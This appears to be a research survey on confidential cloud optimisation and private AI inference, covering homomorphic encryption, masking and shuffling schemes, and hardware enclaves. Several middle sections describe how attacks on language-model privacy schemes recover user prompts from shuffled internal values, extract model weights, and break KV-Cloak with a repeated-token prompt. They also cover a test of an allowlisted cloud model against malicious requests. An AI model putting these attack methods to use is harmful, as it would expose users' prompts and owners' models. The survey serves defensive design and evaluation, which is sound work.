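The protocol protects the data only if the cloud and the key holder both follow it and don't collude. The key holder also has to take part in every step, so if the manufacturer holds the key, it must stay online throughout the run.

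Alexandru and colleagues tested the protocol in Python on a 2.2 GHz processor, with 30 steps per problem and 1,024-bit keys. Recent factoring records have made keys of that length unsafe. The running time depended mainly on the number of limits and hardly at all on the number of settings. Adding a network delay of 10 or 20 milliseconds slowed the runs considerably because each comparison takes many messages.

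They also propose a quicker version without the comparison protocol. The cloud multiplies the price by a random positive number, and the key holder decrypts the product, replaces it with 0 if it is negative, and sends it back encrypted. The key holder can't tell how large the price is, but it sees the sign, which shows whether the limit affects the answer. If the limit is 2, a positive price and an answer of 2 together reveal the limit. If the limit is 5, the negative sign shows that the limit doesn't affect the answer, so a key holder that also knows the 4 can calculate the −12 with certainty from the answer of 3.

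### Replacing limits with polynomials

*A polynomial-based QCQP solver for encrypted optimization* (Schlor, Iannelli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no key holder during the run. The method replaces the constraint with a penalty that uses only additions and multiplications and gets steeper at every step.

Suppose the setting must stay between 0 and 2. The function g(x) = (x − 1)² is below 1 inside this range, exactly 1 at both ends and above 1 outside. Raising g to a high power therefore gives almost nothing inside the range and a very large number outside. At step k, the cloud takes one gradient step on

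f(x) + (m/k)·g(x)ᵏ,

where m controls the strength of the penalty. It has to be at least 2 for this objective, but the cloud can't see that, so the manufacturer supplies a safe upper bound, say 4. The minimum of the penalised function is 1.67 at the first step, 1.84 at the second and 1.89 at the third, and it approaches 2 as k grows. Starting from the middle of the range, the search itself goes 1, 1.67, 1.77, 1.83, 1.87.

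Schlor and colleagues prove that the search converges to the right answer and never leaves the permitted range. A plant's owner can therefore stop after any number of steps and still get a setting that respects the limits. However, the steps must shrink as the penalty gets steeper, and setting m higher than necessary slows the search further.

The method also uses up levels quickly. The slope of the penalty at step k contains (x − 1) to the power 2k − 1, so the tenth step needs a nineteenth power. By my count from the formula, ten steps would take more than 30 levels if the cloud ran them in order, compared with nine multiplications without the limit. That would probably require bootstrapping.

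The method also restricts the kinds of limits it can handle. They must form a single range or, with several settings, a region shaped like an ellipse. Separate upper and lower limits on ten settings don't fit because they form a box, which has corners. If the ends of the range are secret, either the owner must supply an encrypted number that involves dividing by the square of the range's width, or the cloud must do an encrypted division. Schlor and colleagues call the first option a strong assumption, although a manufacturer that knows its own limits could do the division before encrypting. They report no encrypted runs, so it isn't yet clear how long the method takes in practice.

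### What "encrypted" optimisation leaves readable

The 2018 paper by Alexandru, Morari and Pappas concerns model predictive control, a common way to run industrial plants. The controller predicts how the plant will respond over the next few time steps, finds the sequence of control moves that minimises a quadratic objective function, makes the first move, then plans again with new measurements. Tables of numbers in the objective function set how heavily the operator penalises each deviation and each control move.

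In the paper, these cost tables are public, as are the model of the plant and the number of time steps it looks ahead. Only the measurements, the control moves and the limits are secret. The cloud can therefore read the 4 in the plant's objective. It can also read the rule for calculating the −12 from the latest measurements, so the −12 is secret only because the measurements are.

The paper justifies this on the grounds that the parameters are intrinsic to the system and that somebody could guess or identify them. That is plausible for the physics of a cooling tank, which a competent rival could estimate, but much less so for the cost tables, which express what the operator wants. A manufacturer that treats its trade-off between energy and spoilage as a trade secret would be revealing it to the cloud.

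The running times are still useful because they show how long comparisons take. In one version, the client decrypts the result of every step, applies the limits itself and encrypts the numbers again. In the other, two servers that must not collude do this between them, so the client only encrypts its measurements and limits at the start and decrypts the control move at the end. The table gives the time for 50 steps with 16 binary digits after the point.

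| Size of the problem | Client applies the limits | Two servers compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 measured quantities, 2 controls | 1.2 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 10 measured quantities, 10 controls | 13 seconds | 123 seconds |
| 50 measured quantities, 30 controls | 84 seconds | 458 seconds |

Either version is fast enough to solve the smaller problems for a tank that needs a new setting every few minutes. But the tests used 512-bit keys, which are far too short to be safe, and longer keys would slow every operation. It is also unclear what the client gains from its version. Its computer has to encrypt and decrypt numbers 50 times for each control move, and it could almost certainly solve a problem with two controls sooner by itself.

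A year later, Alexandru and Pappas (2019), in *Secure Multi-party Computation for Cloud-based Control*, hid the plant model and the cost tables as well. They used labelled homomorphic encryption, which extends an additive scheme such as Paillier's so that the cloud can multiply two secret numbers once. The owner splits each number into a pseudorandom part, which it encrypts, and a remainder, which it sends in readable form. To multiply 4 by 2, it might split the 4 into 9 and −5, and the 2 into 5 and −3. The cloud sees −5 and −3 and has encryptions of 9 and 5, so it can compute an encryption of

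(−5)(−3) + 9·(−3) + 5·(−5) = −37.

This is the right answer, 8, minus 9 × 5. Whoever decrypts it can regenerate the 9 and the 5 from a key and add back the 45. The cloud can't multiply a result in this form by another secret number. But each gradient step needs only one such multiplication, and the parties have to communicate at every step anyway to apply the limits.

The titles and abstracts of such papers don't always make these differences clear, so an owner has to check which numbers the cloud receives in readable form.

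| Design | What the cloud can read | What it cannot read | Who must help at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandru and colleagues, quadratic optimisation | The 4 | The −12, the limits, the answer | The key holder |
| Alexandru and colleagues, predictive control | The cost tables and the plant model | Measurements, limits, control moves | The client or a second server |
| Alexandru and Pappas | The form of the problem | All of the above | A second party |
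| Schlor and colleagues | The form of the problem, a bound on the penalty | The 4, the −12, the limits, the answer | Nobody |

### Searching with readable results

All these designs assume that the owner can write the objective down, but often it can't. The plant may have to run a batch of sugar at each setting to find out how well that setting works, and every batch costs money. Bayesian optimisation is designed for such cases. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model to predict the result at every untried setting and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks a setting to try next that looks either good or informative.

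This would be awkward under encryption because updating the model involves exponentials and inverting a matrix, and picking the next setting means finding the largest of many numbers. Kharkovskii and colleagues, who used the example of the hospital with the expensive test, instead scramble the inputs and let the service provider see the results.

The scrambling multiplies each input by a table of random numbers. The distances between inputs, which are all that the statistical model needs, stay roughly the same. The provider therefore sees

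- how many possible inputs there are, and roughly how far apart they lie
- which inputs it has tried, and the result of each
- its own model's prediction for all the others.

For the sugar plant, suppose the scrambling multiplies each setting by −1.7. The provider sees the points 0, −1.7, −3.4, −5.1 and so on, and gets back the values 0, −10, −16 and −18. It doesn't know which cooling setting −5.1 stands for, but it knows that this is the best point, that the next point is worse by 2, and that the objective is a quadratic. It has learned most of the functional distribution, and if it finds out the −1.7, it can calculate the 4 and the −12 as well.

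The privacy guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much a release can depend on any single record. If one patient's record changes by a small, fixed amount, the probability of any particular scrambled dataset can change by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. Researchers typically choose an ε below 10, and with ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. This makes sense for a hospital, which wants to protect individual patients. It doesn't protect the objective's values, and Kharkovskii and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

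Their approach protects the vendor better than FHE in the cloud would, because the vendor runs its search method on its own machines and sends out only its choices. Neither the owner nor a cloud operator sees the code.

### Training a model on encrypted data

Training a model is also an optimisation. The objective measures the model's errors on the training data, so its formula may be public while the numbers in it, which come from the data, are secret. Nikolaenko and colleagues' ridge regression example had the same numbers as the sugar plant's objective. Training on encrypted data is therefore good evidence of what it takes to minimise an objective whose parameters are all secret.

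Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, trained small classifiers on encrypted data. The client encrypts its data and sends them to a server, which carries out all the gradient steps without anyone decrypting anything in between, then returns an encrypted model. One classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, and another used a credit dataset. Each gradient step used about 100 records.

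With 50 processor threads and standard 128-bit security, one step on the handwritten digits took 350 seconds, so a hundred steps would take almost ten hours. With smaller ciphertexts and a newer processor, each step took 58 seconds. The classifier identified about 94% of the digits correctly in both cases.

The client in this system also wants to publish the trained model without exposing individual records, so it adds encrypted noise to every step. The usual method first caps each record's influence, which requires comparisons, square roots and divisions. Under encryption, that takes 24 levels per step and 1,814 seconds. Zhou and colleagues avoid the cap by adding a penalty that keeps the model's weights small, much as Schlor and colleagues keep a setting within its range. This reduces each step to nine levels. A manufacturer that doesn't publish its model could leave out the noise, but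 it would save little time, since ordinary training, which adds no noise to the steps, took 351 seconds per step.

The penalty also helps with non-polynomial functions. These are replaced by polynomials, which fail if a number leaves the range they were designed for. In one test with the usual method, a square-root approximation meant for numbers from 0 to 10 made the training diverge after ten steps. The server would have kept computing, and the client would have discovered the failure only after decrypting the model. With the penalty, Zhou and colleagues can prove in advance that the numbers will almost certainly stay within range. Their proof applies to smooth objectives with a single valley, such as the sugar plant's, but not to neural networks in general.

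Optimisation is much easier when less of it is encrypted. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes software that lets hospitals fit a joint statistical model without sharing patient records. An ordinary optimisation program proposes values for the model's parameters. Each hospital calculates on its own computer how well these values fit its unencrypted patient data, then encrypts the resulting number. An aggregator adds up the encrypted numbers, and the program receives the decrypted total and proposes new values.

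Narasimhan tested this on data from 235 lymphoma patients, divided into three groups that stood in for hospitals. The model related survival to five measurements of gene activity. The encrypted version gave the same coefficients as the unencrypted one to within 0.0000000005, and the optimisation program needed no changes. But all the parties ran in a single session on one computer, so the test did not measure delays between real hospitals.

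The program gets the objective's value at every point it tries, so it can choose its next step freely and stop when it has converged. Narasimhan warns that a party who chooses the points can often use these values to reconstruct the function, which is a weakness if the objective is secret. A vendor who ran the sugar plant's search this way would need only two values to reconstruct the plant's objective.

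## Are masking and scrambling adequate substitutes for encryption?

Because FHE is slow, many systems disguise a problem instead of encrypting it. The owner changes the numbers in a secret way, the cloud computes on them with ordinary software at ordinary speed, and the owner reverses the change in the answer. Whether this keeps the problem secret depends largely on what the cloud already knows about it.

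### A secret change of variables

Suppose the manufacturer picks two secret numbers, 5 and 1, and replaces the cooling setting x with 5z + 1. Its objective, 2x² − 12x, becomes 50z² − 40z − 10. It drops the −10, which doesn't affect where the minimum lies, and sends the 50 and the −40 to the cloud. The cloud finds the minimum at z = 0.4, and the manufacturer calculates x = 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3.

The answer is exact, and the disguise takes the plant a few multiplications. With many settings, a secret table of numbers replaces the 5, and a secret list replaces the 1. This is called an affine transformation.

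The cloud can't work out the 4 and the −12 from 50z² − 40z alone, because a suitable pair of secret numbers turns any quadratic with a minimum into this one, apart from the constant. But suppose the cloud knows that cooling settings run from 0 to 6. The manufacturer has to disguise these limits too, so it tells the cloud that z must lie between −0.2 and 1. The cloud divides 6 by 1.2 to get the 5, uses the lower limit to get the 1, and reverses the disguise. (A factor of −5 also fits, but it leads to the same objective.)

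Hosseinalizadeh, Schlüter and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Analysis of Affine Transformations in Cloud-based MPC*, studied how much a cloud could recover from disguised predictive control problems. They assumed that the cloud knew the method and the general form of the problem, but not the secret numbers.

A small example shows how their main attack works. Let w be a tank's temperature error and u the control move. The objective is 4w² + u², and the error one minute later is 0.9w + 0.1u. The manufacturer disguises u by replacing it with v = u + 3w and keeps the 3 secret. The cloud receives the objective 13w² − 6wv + v² and the formula for the next error, 0.6w + 0.1v.

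Control engineers usually penalise errors and control moves separately, so the cloud can assume that the original objective had no term multiplying the two. The −6 must therefore come from the disguise, which means the secret number is 3. The cloud then recovers the original 4 by subtracting 9 from 13, and the original 0.9 by adding 0.3 to 0.6.

The full method also rescales w and u by secret amounts. That hides the 4 but not the 0.9, which describes how quickly the tank recovers and could help a saboteur. Hosseinalizadeh and colleagues prove that adding random offsets or extra dimensions, or choosing a new disguise for every problem, doesn't stop the attack. The attack fails if the original objective contains terms that multiply errors by control moves.

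A plant can reveal less by merging its process model into the objective before disguising it, and by shuffling the limits so that the cloud can't tell which is which. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, the cloud could then only approximate the tanks' response rates, which Hosseinalizadeh and colleagues still count as a leak.

### Shuffled neural networks

A similar trick works for a neural network. In an earlier example, a layer multiplied the list (5, 6) by the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) to get (17, 39). If the owner swaps the inputs to (6, 5) and the columns of the table to match, giving rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), the result is still (17, 39). Shuffling also leaves many non-linear steps intact because they apply to each number separately, so the server needs no polynomial approximations for them.

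Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, propose a method of this family called Equivariant Encryption. "Equivariant" means computing on a disguised input gives a disguised version of the right output. The developers, at Nesa Research, transform the model once in advance and permute the tokens of prompts and answers under a secret mapping. They claim almost no added delay, outputs that match the ordinary model's, and "complete server blindness". They attribute the security of homomorphic encryption to lattices and number theory, and that of their own method to a "large combinatorial space".

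The formal definition of Equivariant Encryption requires only that decryption recover the original data and that computing on encrypted data give the right result after decryption. Neither condition requires secrecy, since a method that left the data unchanged would satisfy both.

A large number of possible keys doesn't by itself make scrambling secure. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because the letter that stands for E is still the most common. Buban and colleagues discuss an attacker who collects scrambled prompts and answers and looks for a mapping that makes them consistent with the model. The difficulty of that search depends not only on the number of mappings but also on how much text the attacker has and how predictable that text is.

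### Recovering prompts from shuffled values

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hidden No More* that an observer can recover prompts almost perfectly from a language model's internal values. They gave more detail on shuffled values in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), where they broke the schemes PermLLM, STIP and Centaur. They did not test Equivariant Encryption.

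*PermLLM* (2024) argues that nobody will guess how a set of values was shuffled, because there are more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orderings. It concedes that the scheme is not provably secure in the information-theoretic sense, and that an adversary with exponential computing power could try every possible prompt and compare the results.

The attack needs little computation to make that comparison. Most language models process text from left to right, so the internal values for the first token depend on that token alone. The server runs the model on every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one whose values match. It then tries every possible second token after the first, and so on. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a prompt of 50 tokens takes at most 6.4 million trials, instead of the 128,000⁵⁰ needed to try every possible prompt. By trying likely tokens first, Thomas and colleagues reduced this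 to about 100 trials per token and decoded a 50-token prompt in around two minutes.

Shuffling the numbers within each token's list hardly helps, because the attacker can sort both lists before comparing them. The lists (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker looks for the list that depends on only one token, then the list that depends on that token and one other, and so on.

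Thomas and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. Even with both kinds of shuffling, they recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts perfectly from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama, depending on the layer. Keeping the weights private wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because in STIP and Centaur the server holds a shuffled copy of the weights and can run its trials on that copy.

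They also tried to repair the schemes on Gemma. The table gives the results with both kinds of shuffling. An overlap of 1 means the attacker recovered the whole prompt. The last column compares the model's benchmark score with its original score.

| Change | Overlap with the prompt | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| Slight random noise | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Ten times as much noise | 0.01 | 5.8% |
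| Random values before the prompt | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Combining slight noise with shuffling looks promising, since the small gain in the benchmark score is within its normal variation, but Thomas and colleagues caution that an improved attack might succeed. In *Hidden No More*, they propose a different defence, Cascade, which divides each prompt among several servers that must not pool their pieces.

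### Permuted chemical descriptors

Chemists have a version of the same idea, associated with eTOX, a European project in which drug companies pooled toxicity data. A descriptor is a number that describes a molecule, such as its weight or number of rings. A company can shuffle the columns of its descriptor table and remove their names before sharing it. A model that compares molecules by distance, like the kernel method for predicting molecular energies, makes exactly the same predictions from the shuffled table as from the original.

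But a column with values such as 180.2 and 194.2 is probably molecular weight, and those two values fit aspirin and caffeine. A recipient who suspects that a particular molecule is in the table can calculate its descriptors and look for a row with the same values in any order. Shuffling therefore protects unusual molecules, which a recipient is less likely to guess, better than known ones. A few matches would reveal which column is which. Rescaling each column by a secret amount would make this harder, but a recipient who recognised several molecules could work out the scales.

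The manufacturer's two-parameter objective is an extreme case, because 4 and −12 in a different order are still 4 and −12.

### Attacks from 2026

A model's weights can leak in a similar way. Some systems encrypt the multiplications by the weights but let the customer compute the non-linear steps on shuffled, unencrypted values. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked this design from the customer's side in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*.

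The customer obtains several sets of values that are almost identical but shuffled differently. If one set is (0.31, −1.20, 0.84) and the next is (0.85, 0.30, −1.21), it is easy to see which numbers belong together. The small differences come from rounding errors in the encryption protocol, since tokens are discrete and the customer can't make two prompts almost identical. After matching the values, the customer solves linear equations for the weights. The recovered rows and columns are in a different order from the originals, but the copy computes the same thing. Li and colleagues extracted the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, with about a dollar's worth of queries.

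Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke KV-Cloak in November (*When Shuffling Fails*, 2026). KV-Cloak protects the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. It rotates each block of the cache with secret matrices, adds a marker to one row, and shuffles the rows into a new order each time.

The attacker, who might work for the cloud operator, submits a prompt that repeats a single token. This makes all the rows identical, so shuffling them changes only the marker's position. A block of four rows has 24 possible shuffles but only four distinguishable results. Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated rows and exposes the secret tables. Because KV-Cloak reuses those tables, the attacker can decode other customers' blocks.

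Yi and colleagues recovered every token in 3,000 real user prompts, though not the order within each block. A language model could restore much of the order. When a program had to pick the right password, card number or similar secret from 100 candidates, it succeeded 97.5% of the time. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw. Changing the tables between requests stops the attacker from reusing them, but the paper proposes ordinary authenticated encryption as a replacement, which suits a cache because nobody computes on it while it is stored.

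### The defenders' case

Masking and scrambling remain attractive because they work on models far too large for FHE. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, a system from ByteDance. The customer secretly permutes the model's vocabulary, adds noise to the weights and multiplies them by secret tables, then uploads the result. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, AloePri ran as fast as the ordinary model and lost 0% to 3.5% in accuracy. By contrast, FHE makes the much smaller Bel-0 about 70 times slower.

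Lin and colleagues also point out that many data centres have older chips without enclaves, and that their method works with existing software. Several known attacks against it recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. The earlier disguises they tested did much worse, and some lost more than 30% in accuracy while still letting attackers recover over half the tokens.

*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) uses secret rotations instead of shuffles. A rotation can turn (3, 4) into (5, 0), so sorting the numbers no longer reveals a match. The paper's design, ConjFormer, needs a small change to the model and some retraining, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4%. In tests on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, the share of tokens that appeared among an attacker's ten best guesses fell from over 35% to at most 1.3%.

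Yukhimchuk and colleagues state that ConjFormer is not a cryptographic mechanism. Rotation preserves lengths (both lists above have length 5) and distances, and the server can also see when a token repeats. The researchers warn that reusing a key, or letting the server learn some of the original text, may allow stronger attacks than the ones they tried.

Public weights are another danger. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) explains that a server with both the original and the shuffled weights can compare them to calculate the secret shuffle. ConjFormer's customers therefore retrain the model privately before disguising it. GELO generates a new secret table for every batch inside an enclave, so customers must again trust the hardware.

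### What each guarantee depends on

To read a CKKS ciphertext without the key, an attacker has to solve a well-defined mathematical problem, ring learning with errors. Knowing that the settings run from 0 to 6, or that a prompt repeats one word, doesn't make the problem easier.

An owner who relies on a disguise has to predict what the observer knows. The tank controller's disguise failed because engineers write objectives in a standard form, and KV-Cloak failed because an attacker could choose a prompt. Test results such as AloePri's 5% measure the effectiveness of known attacks but can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of.

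Random masks can be secure. The regression system of Nikolaenko and colleagues used them to hide the sums from the key holder, but the evaluator then needed a garbled circuit to finish the calculation. A single cloud can run an ordinary program on disguised numbers only if the disguise preserves the relationships the program uses, such as distances, and an attacker can use those relationships too.

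Masking or scrambling may be enough if the alternative is to send the data unprotected, the secret soon loses its value, and the observer knows little about the subject. The owner should also change the secret numbers often and keep outsiders from submitting inputs to be processed with them. A general cloud operator that handles one plant's merged and shuffled control problem might meet these conditions. The vendor probably wouldn't, because it specialises in such plants and knows what their objectives and limits usually look like. Encryption is the safer choice for a trade-off that the manufacturer wants to hide for years, and the objective is small enough to make encryption practical.

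### Keeping the secret inside the firm

A firm can also remove confidential items before sending anything out. In *SABLE*, Li and Kim (2026) built a system that lets a cloud language model tune analog circuits without seeing the chip manufacturer's confidential process data. The model proposes component sizes, and a program inside the firm checks them, runs the simulator and returns selected measurements.

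Li and Kim assume a "curious-but-passive" provider, which may store and analyse everything it receives but doesn't break into the firm's computers. They also assume the model's requests may be malicious. The main protection is a set of allowlists. The model can call only 28 approved functions, change only named design variables and read only 20 kinds of measurement from each component. A second filter removes confidential names and file paths from free text, but it is less dependable because it recognises only the patterns it has been given.

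The leak detector found no leaks in eight prepared attacks, two readings of real circuits and ten sessions with an attacking language model. But the test was small. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of succeeding, all twenty would still fail about 12% of the time. The detector also searched only for planted test secrets and the text filter's patterns, so it could miss a real name that the filter had missed.

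The models could still do useful work. With one run per task, seven of eleven successfully tuned a 20 GHz oscillator within 15 rounds, and four of eleven succeeded on a harder amplifier task. But filtering too much can be misleading. When Li and Kim switched off one group of measurements in a simpler version of the oscillator task, the system reported success after two rounds instead of three because it no longer checked that part of the specification.

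The provider can read everything the allowlists let through, and Li and Kim acknowledge that it might combine many measurements to infer confidential component data. The model also receives the design targets and the results of each attempt. A sugar plant that copied this arrangement would protect its recipes and file names but reveal its objective.

The plant could send back less by telling the vendor only whether each new setting is better or worse than the last. For a quadratic with a minimum at 3, the answer depends only on which setting is closer to 3. The vendor could still find the best setting, because some search methods need only comparisons, but no number of these answers would reveal the 4 or the −12.

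## How do hardware enclaves limit access to code and models, and how have they failed?

An enclave lets a program work on the actual numbers, 4 and −12, in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The program can use ordinary software, run at nearly normal speed and return an exact answer, so the owner doesn't need polynomial approximations or a disguise. But the owner has to trust the chip and the code inside the enclave, and control who can get the key.

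### One session from start to finish

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for AI models that would also suit the sugar plant. The manufacturer would keep its objective in a small model file and run a key service on its own computer, while the cloud operator would run the machine.

1. The manufacturer encrypts the model under a data key, wraps the data key under a wrapping key, and uploads both results. The operator sees how large the file is but can't read it.
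2. A loader on the operator's machine starts the enclave. The operator can read the program it loads, which contains no secrets. Once the program is running, even the machine's operating system can't read its memory, and the hardware switches off debugging tools that could reveal what it is doing.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The enclave creates a fresh public key and a matching private key, and the hardware signs the fingerprint and the public key together. This signed document is the attestation. The operator can read it as it passes, but the private key stays inside.
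4. The key service checks that genuine hardware signed the document and that the fingerprint is on the manufacturer's approved list. It then unwraps the data key, encrypts it under the enclave's public key, and sends it back through the operator's machine, which can't open it. The wrapping key never leaves the key service.
5. The enclave decrypts the data key and then the model. The 4 and the −12 are now readable inside the enclave and nowhere else in the cloud.
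6. The manufacturer's computer checks the attestation as well, encrypts the latest tank measurements for the enclave, and sends them. The enclave works out the recommended setting, 3, and encrypts it for the manufacturer. The operator sees only that messages went in and out, how long they were and when they passed.

The vendor may have written the program, but it takes no part in the session. It learns nothing unless the program sends data out or the vendor controls the key service.

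Some services skip part of step 6 by ending the customer's encrypted connection at an ordinary server, which passes readable messages on to the enclave. This still protects a secret model, but the operator can read the customer's data. An owner should therefore ask where the service decrypts incoming messages.

Security also depends on where the key service runs. The cloud's own key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could then obtain the key simply by changing the policy. The operator could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service. A key service on the manufacturer's own computer avoids both risks, but the manufacturer has to build it well and check attestations correctly, which is difficult. The key service can also run inside an enclave, so the key never exists outside one.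 The research organisation RAND recommends this for AI models that would be especially dangerous if stolen.

The owner also has to keep the approved list up to date. If the list still includes the fingerprint of an old version with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key, and use the flaw to read the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave has to load a model. That would suit a plant that starts its optimisation once a week.

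### Extending the enclave to a GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover both chips and the connection between them. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have a confidential mode that isolates their memory and produces attestations. In one arrangement, only the GPU can decrypt the model and the data, and the main processor forwards ciphertexts. In another, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the model and the data, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them to the GPU.

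The operator can also attach a GPU that lacks a confidential mode to the main processor's enclave. Data then travels between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". Their paper also doesn't cover the links between GPUs. The largest AI models need many GPUs, so the models' owners have to secure those links separately.

The Canadian company Cohere began selling a service of this kind in September. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes a protected virtual machine paired with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. The main processor uses either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to seal off the whole virtual machine. Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see customer data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report.

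Intel keeps a record of approved hardware and software values and checks each virtual machine against it at start-up. Kerner could not establish whether the system repeats the check for every request. A check at start-up alone cannot detect a problem that develops later.

### Speed compared with FHE

Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a chat system that decrypts messages only inside an enclave with an H100. They found the added delay negligible for models of about 32 billion parameters, whereas the FHE system Bel-0 slows a model a quarter that size about 70-fold. Cohere charges customers nothing extra for the enclave, which suggests that it adds little to the cost of running a model, although a company may have other reasons to keep a launch price low.

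*OpenPcc* (June 2026) still described cryptographic methods as too slow for large language models. Even with Bel-0, they remain too slow for services with long prompts and many users, but they are fast enough for an objective as small as the sugar plant's.

### Private inference at the large AI companies

The LessWrong forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services in enclaves, but that their users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, the outside firms that relay messages, and the systems that look for abuse.

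OpenAI began testing its version, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware. The product has no published price. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a companion system that runs automated safety checks across a customer's requests.

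Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, the arrangement stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys and sends alerts from automated monitoring directly to the customer. As described there, this controls who can read the stored records but doesn't hide a prompt from the machine answering it. To hide the prompt, Anthropic would need something like the enclave design it published with Pattern Labs.

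### Two meanings of "limiting access to code"

In the session above, the manufacturer uses an enclave to keep the cloud operator from reading its objective function. A supplier can use the same hardware to keep customers from copying what it sells them.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a firm that has spent millions of dollars training a specialised model. A customer wants to run the model on its own machines, but could then copy the file and stop paying. The firm delivers the model encrypted and keeps control of the key. A key broker, which also runs in an enclave, releases the key only to a specific version of a specific program with specific settings. If the customer started the same program with different settings, such as an option to save the model to disk, the program wouldn't get the key.

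The supplier can also hide program code this way. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes encrypting the whole software package, which stays unreadable until it reaches an attested enclave. Red Hat argues that attestation must be mutual when the model is proprietary, because the supplier needs proof before releasing the model and the customer needs proof before sending data.

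The sugar plant may need both kinds of protection at once, because the vendor has a search method to hide as well.

### Who reads the code behind the fingerprint?

These two aims conflict, because a fingerprint identifies a program without revealing what it does. If the vendor's program contains a line that sends the objective to the vendor, the hardware will still measure and sign the program, and the attestation will be genuine. The manufacturer is safe only if someone it trusts has read the code and found no such line.

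Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that everyone whose secrets enter the enclave must be able to audit its source code. But the finished program might not match the source, because whoever builds it could add something or an intruder could tamper with the build computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which turns the same source into exactly the same program every time. The manufacturer can then build the program itself and check that its fingerprint matches the attestation. If the vendor's tools don't support reproducible builds, a specialist can compare the finished program with the source.

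Cohere plans to publish the full software behind Model Vault so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. Until then, customers can use attestation to confirm that the service is running the software Cohere approved, but they have to trust Cohere's account of what that software does.

A vendor that refuses to show customers its search method has two main options. It can let an independent auditor read the code in confidence and publish the approved code's fingerprint, but the manufacturer then has to trust the auditor. It can also run the secret method inside a small public program that receives the method as encrypted data, gives it no network access, and encrypts all of the method's output so that only the manufacturer can read it. The manufacturer then needs to check only the public program, because the secret method has no direct way to send the objective to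 anyone else. The method might still leak information through how long it runs.

The fingerprint may also cover less than the owner assumes. Confidential AI explains that an attestation usually describes only what a virtual machine loads when it starts. In its own system, several programs start later on the same virtual machine and would all present the same attestation. Any of them could have asked for another program's key, so the company had to add a separate identity for each one. The manufacturer should check that the fingerprint covers the vendor's optimisation program as well as the operating system.

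### Talaria: splitting a model between an enclave and a provider

A model's provider may prefer not to send its weights to a customer's enclave. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Talaria for this case. The provider keeps the weights on ordinary GPUs and does all the multiplications that use them. The customer's enclave does the steps that need no weights, such as the softmax and the choice of the next token. The customer can see which weight-free steps the model uses, but these are mostly standard.

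The enclave hides each list of numbers from the provider by adding a random mask. It then has to remove the mask's effect from the result without access to the weights. In the earlier example, a layer multiplies the list (5, 6) by the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which gives (17, 39).

1. During set-up, the enclave sends the provider a public list, say (1, 2). The provider multiplies it by the secret table and returns (5, 11).
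2. For each new token, the enclave picks a secret random number, say 7. The mask is 7 times the public list, or (7, 14), so the enclave sends (5, 6) + (7, 14) = (12, 20).
3. The provider multiplies (12, 20) by its table and returns (52, 116).
4. The enclave subtracts 7 × (5, 11) = (35, 77) and gets (17, 39).

Talaria's result is exact, and in tests it produced the same text as the unprotected model every time. Huang and colleagues ran it with models of up to 70 billion parameters. On a model with 8 billion parameters, an existing attack recovered about 97.6% of the prompt's tokens without protection and 1.34% with Talaria. With up to 32 customers, Talaria answered faster than a system that gives each customer a full copy of the model in a separate enclave.

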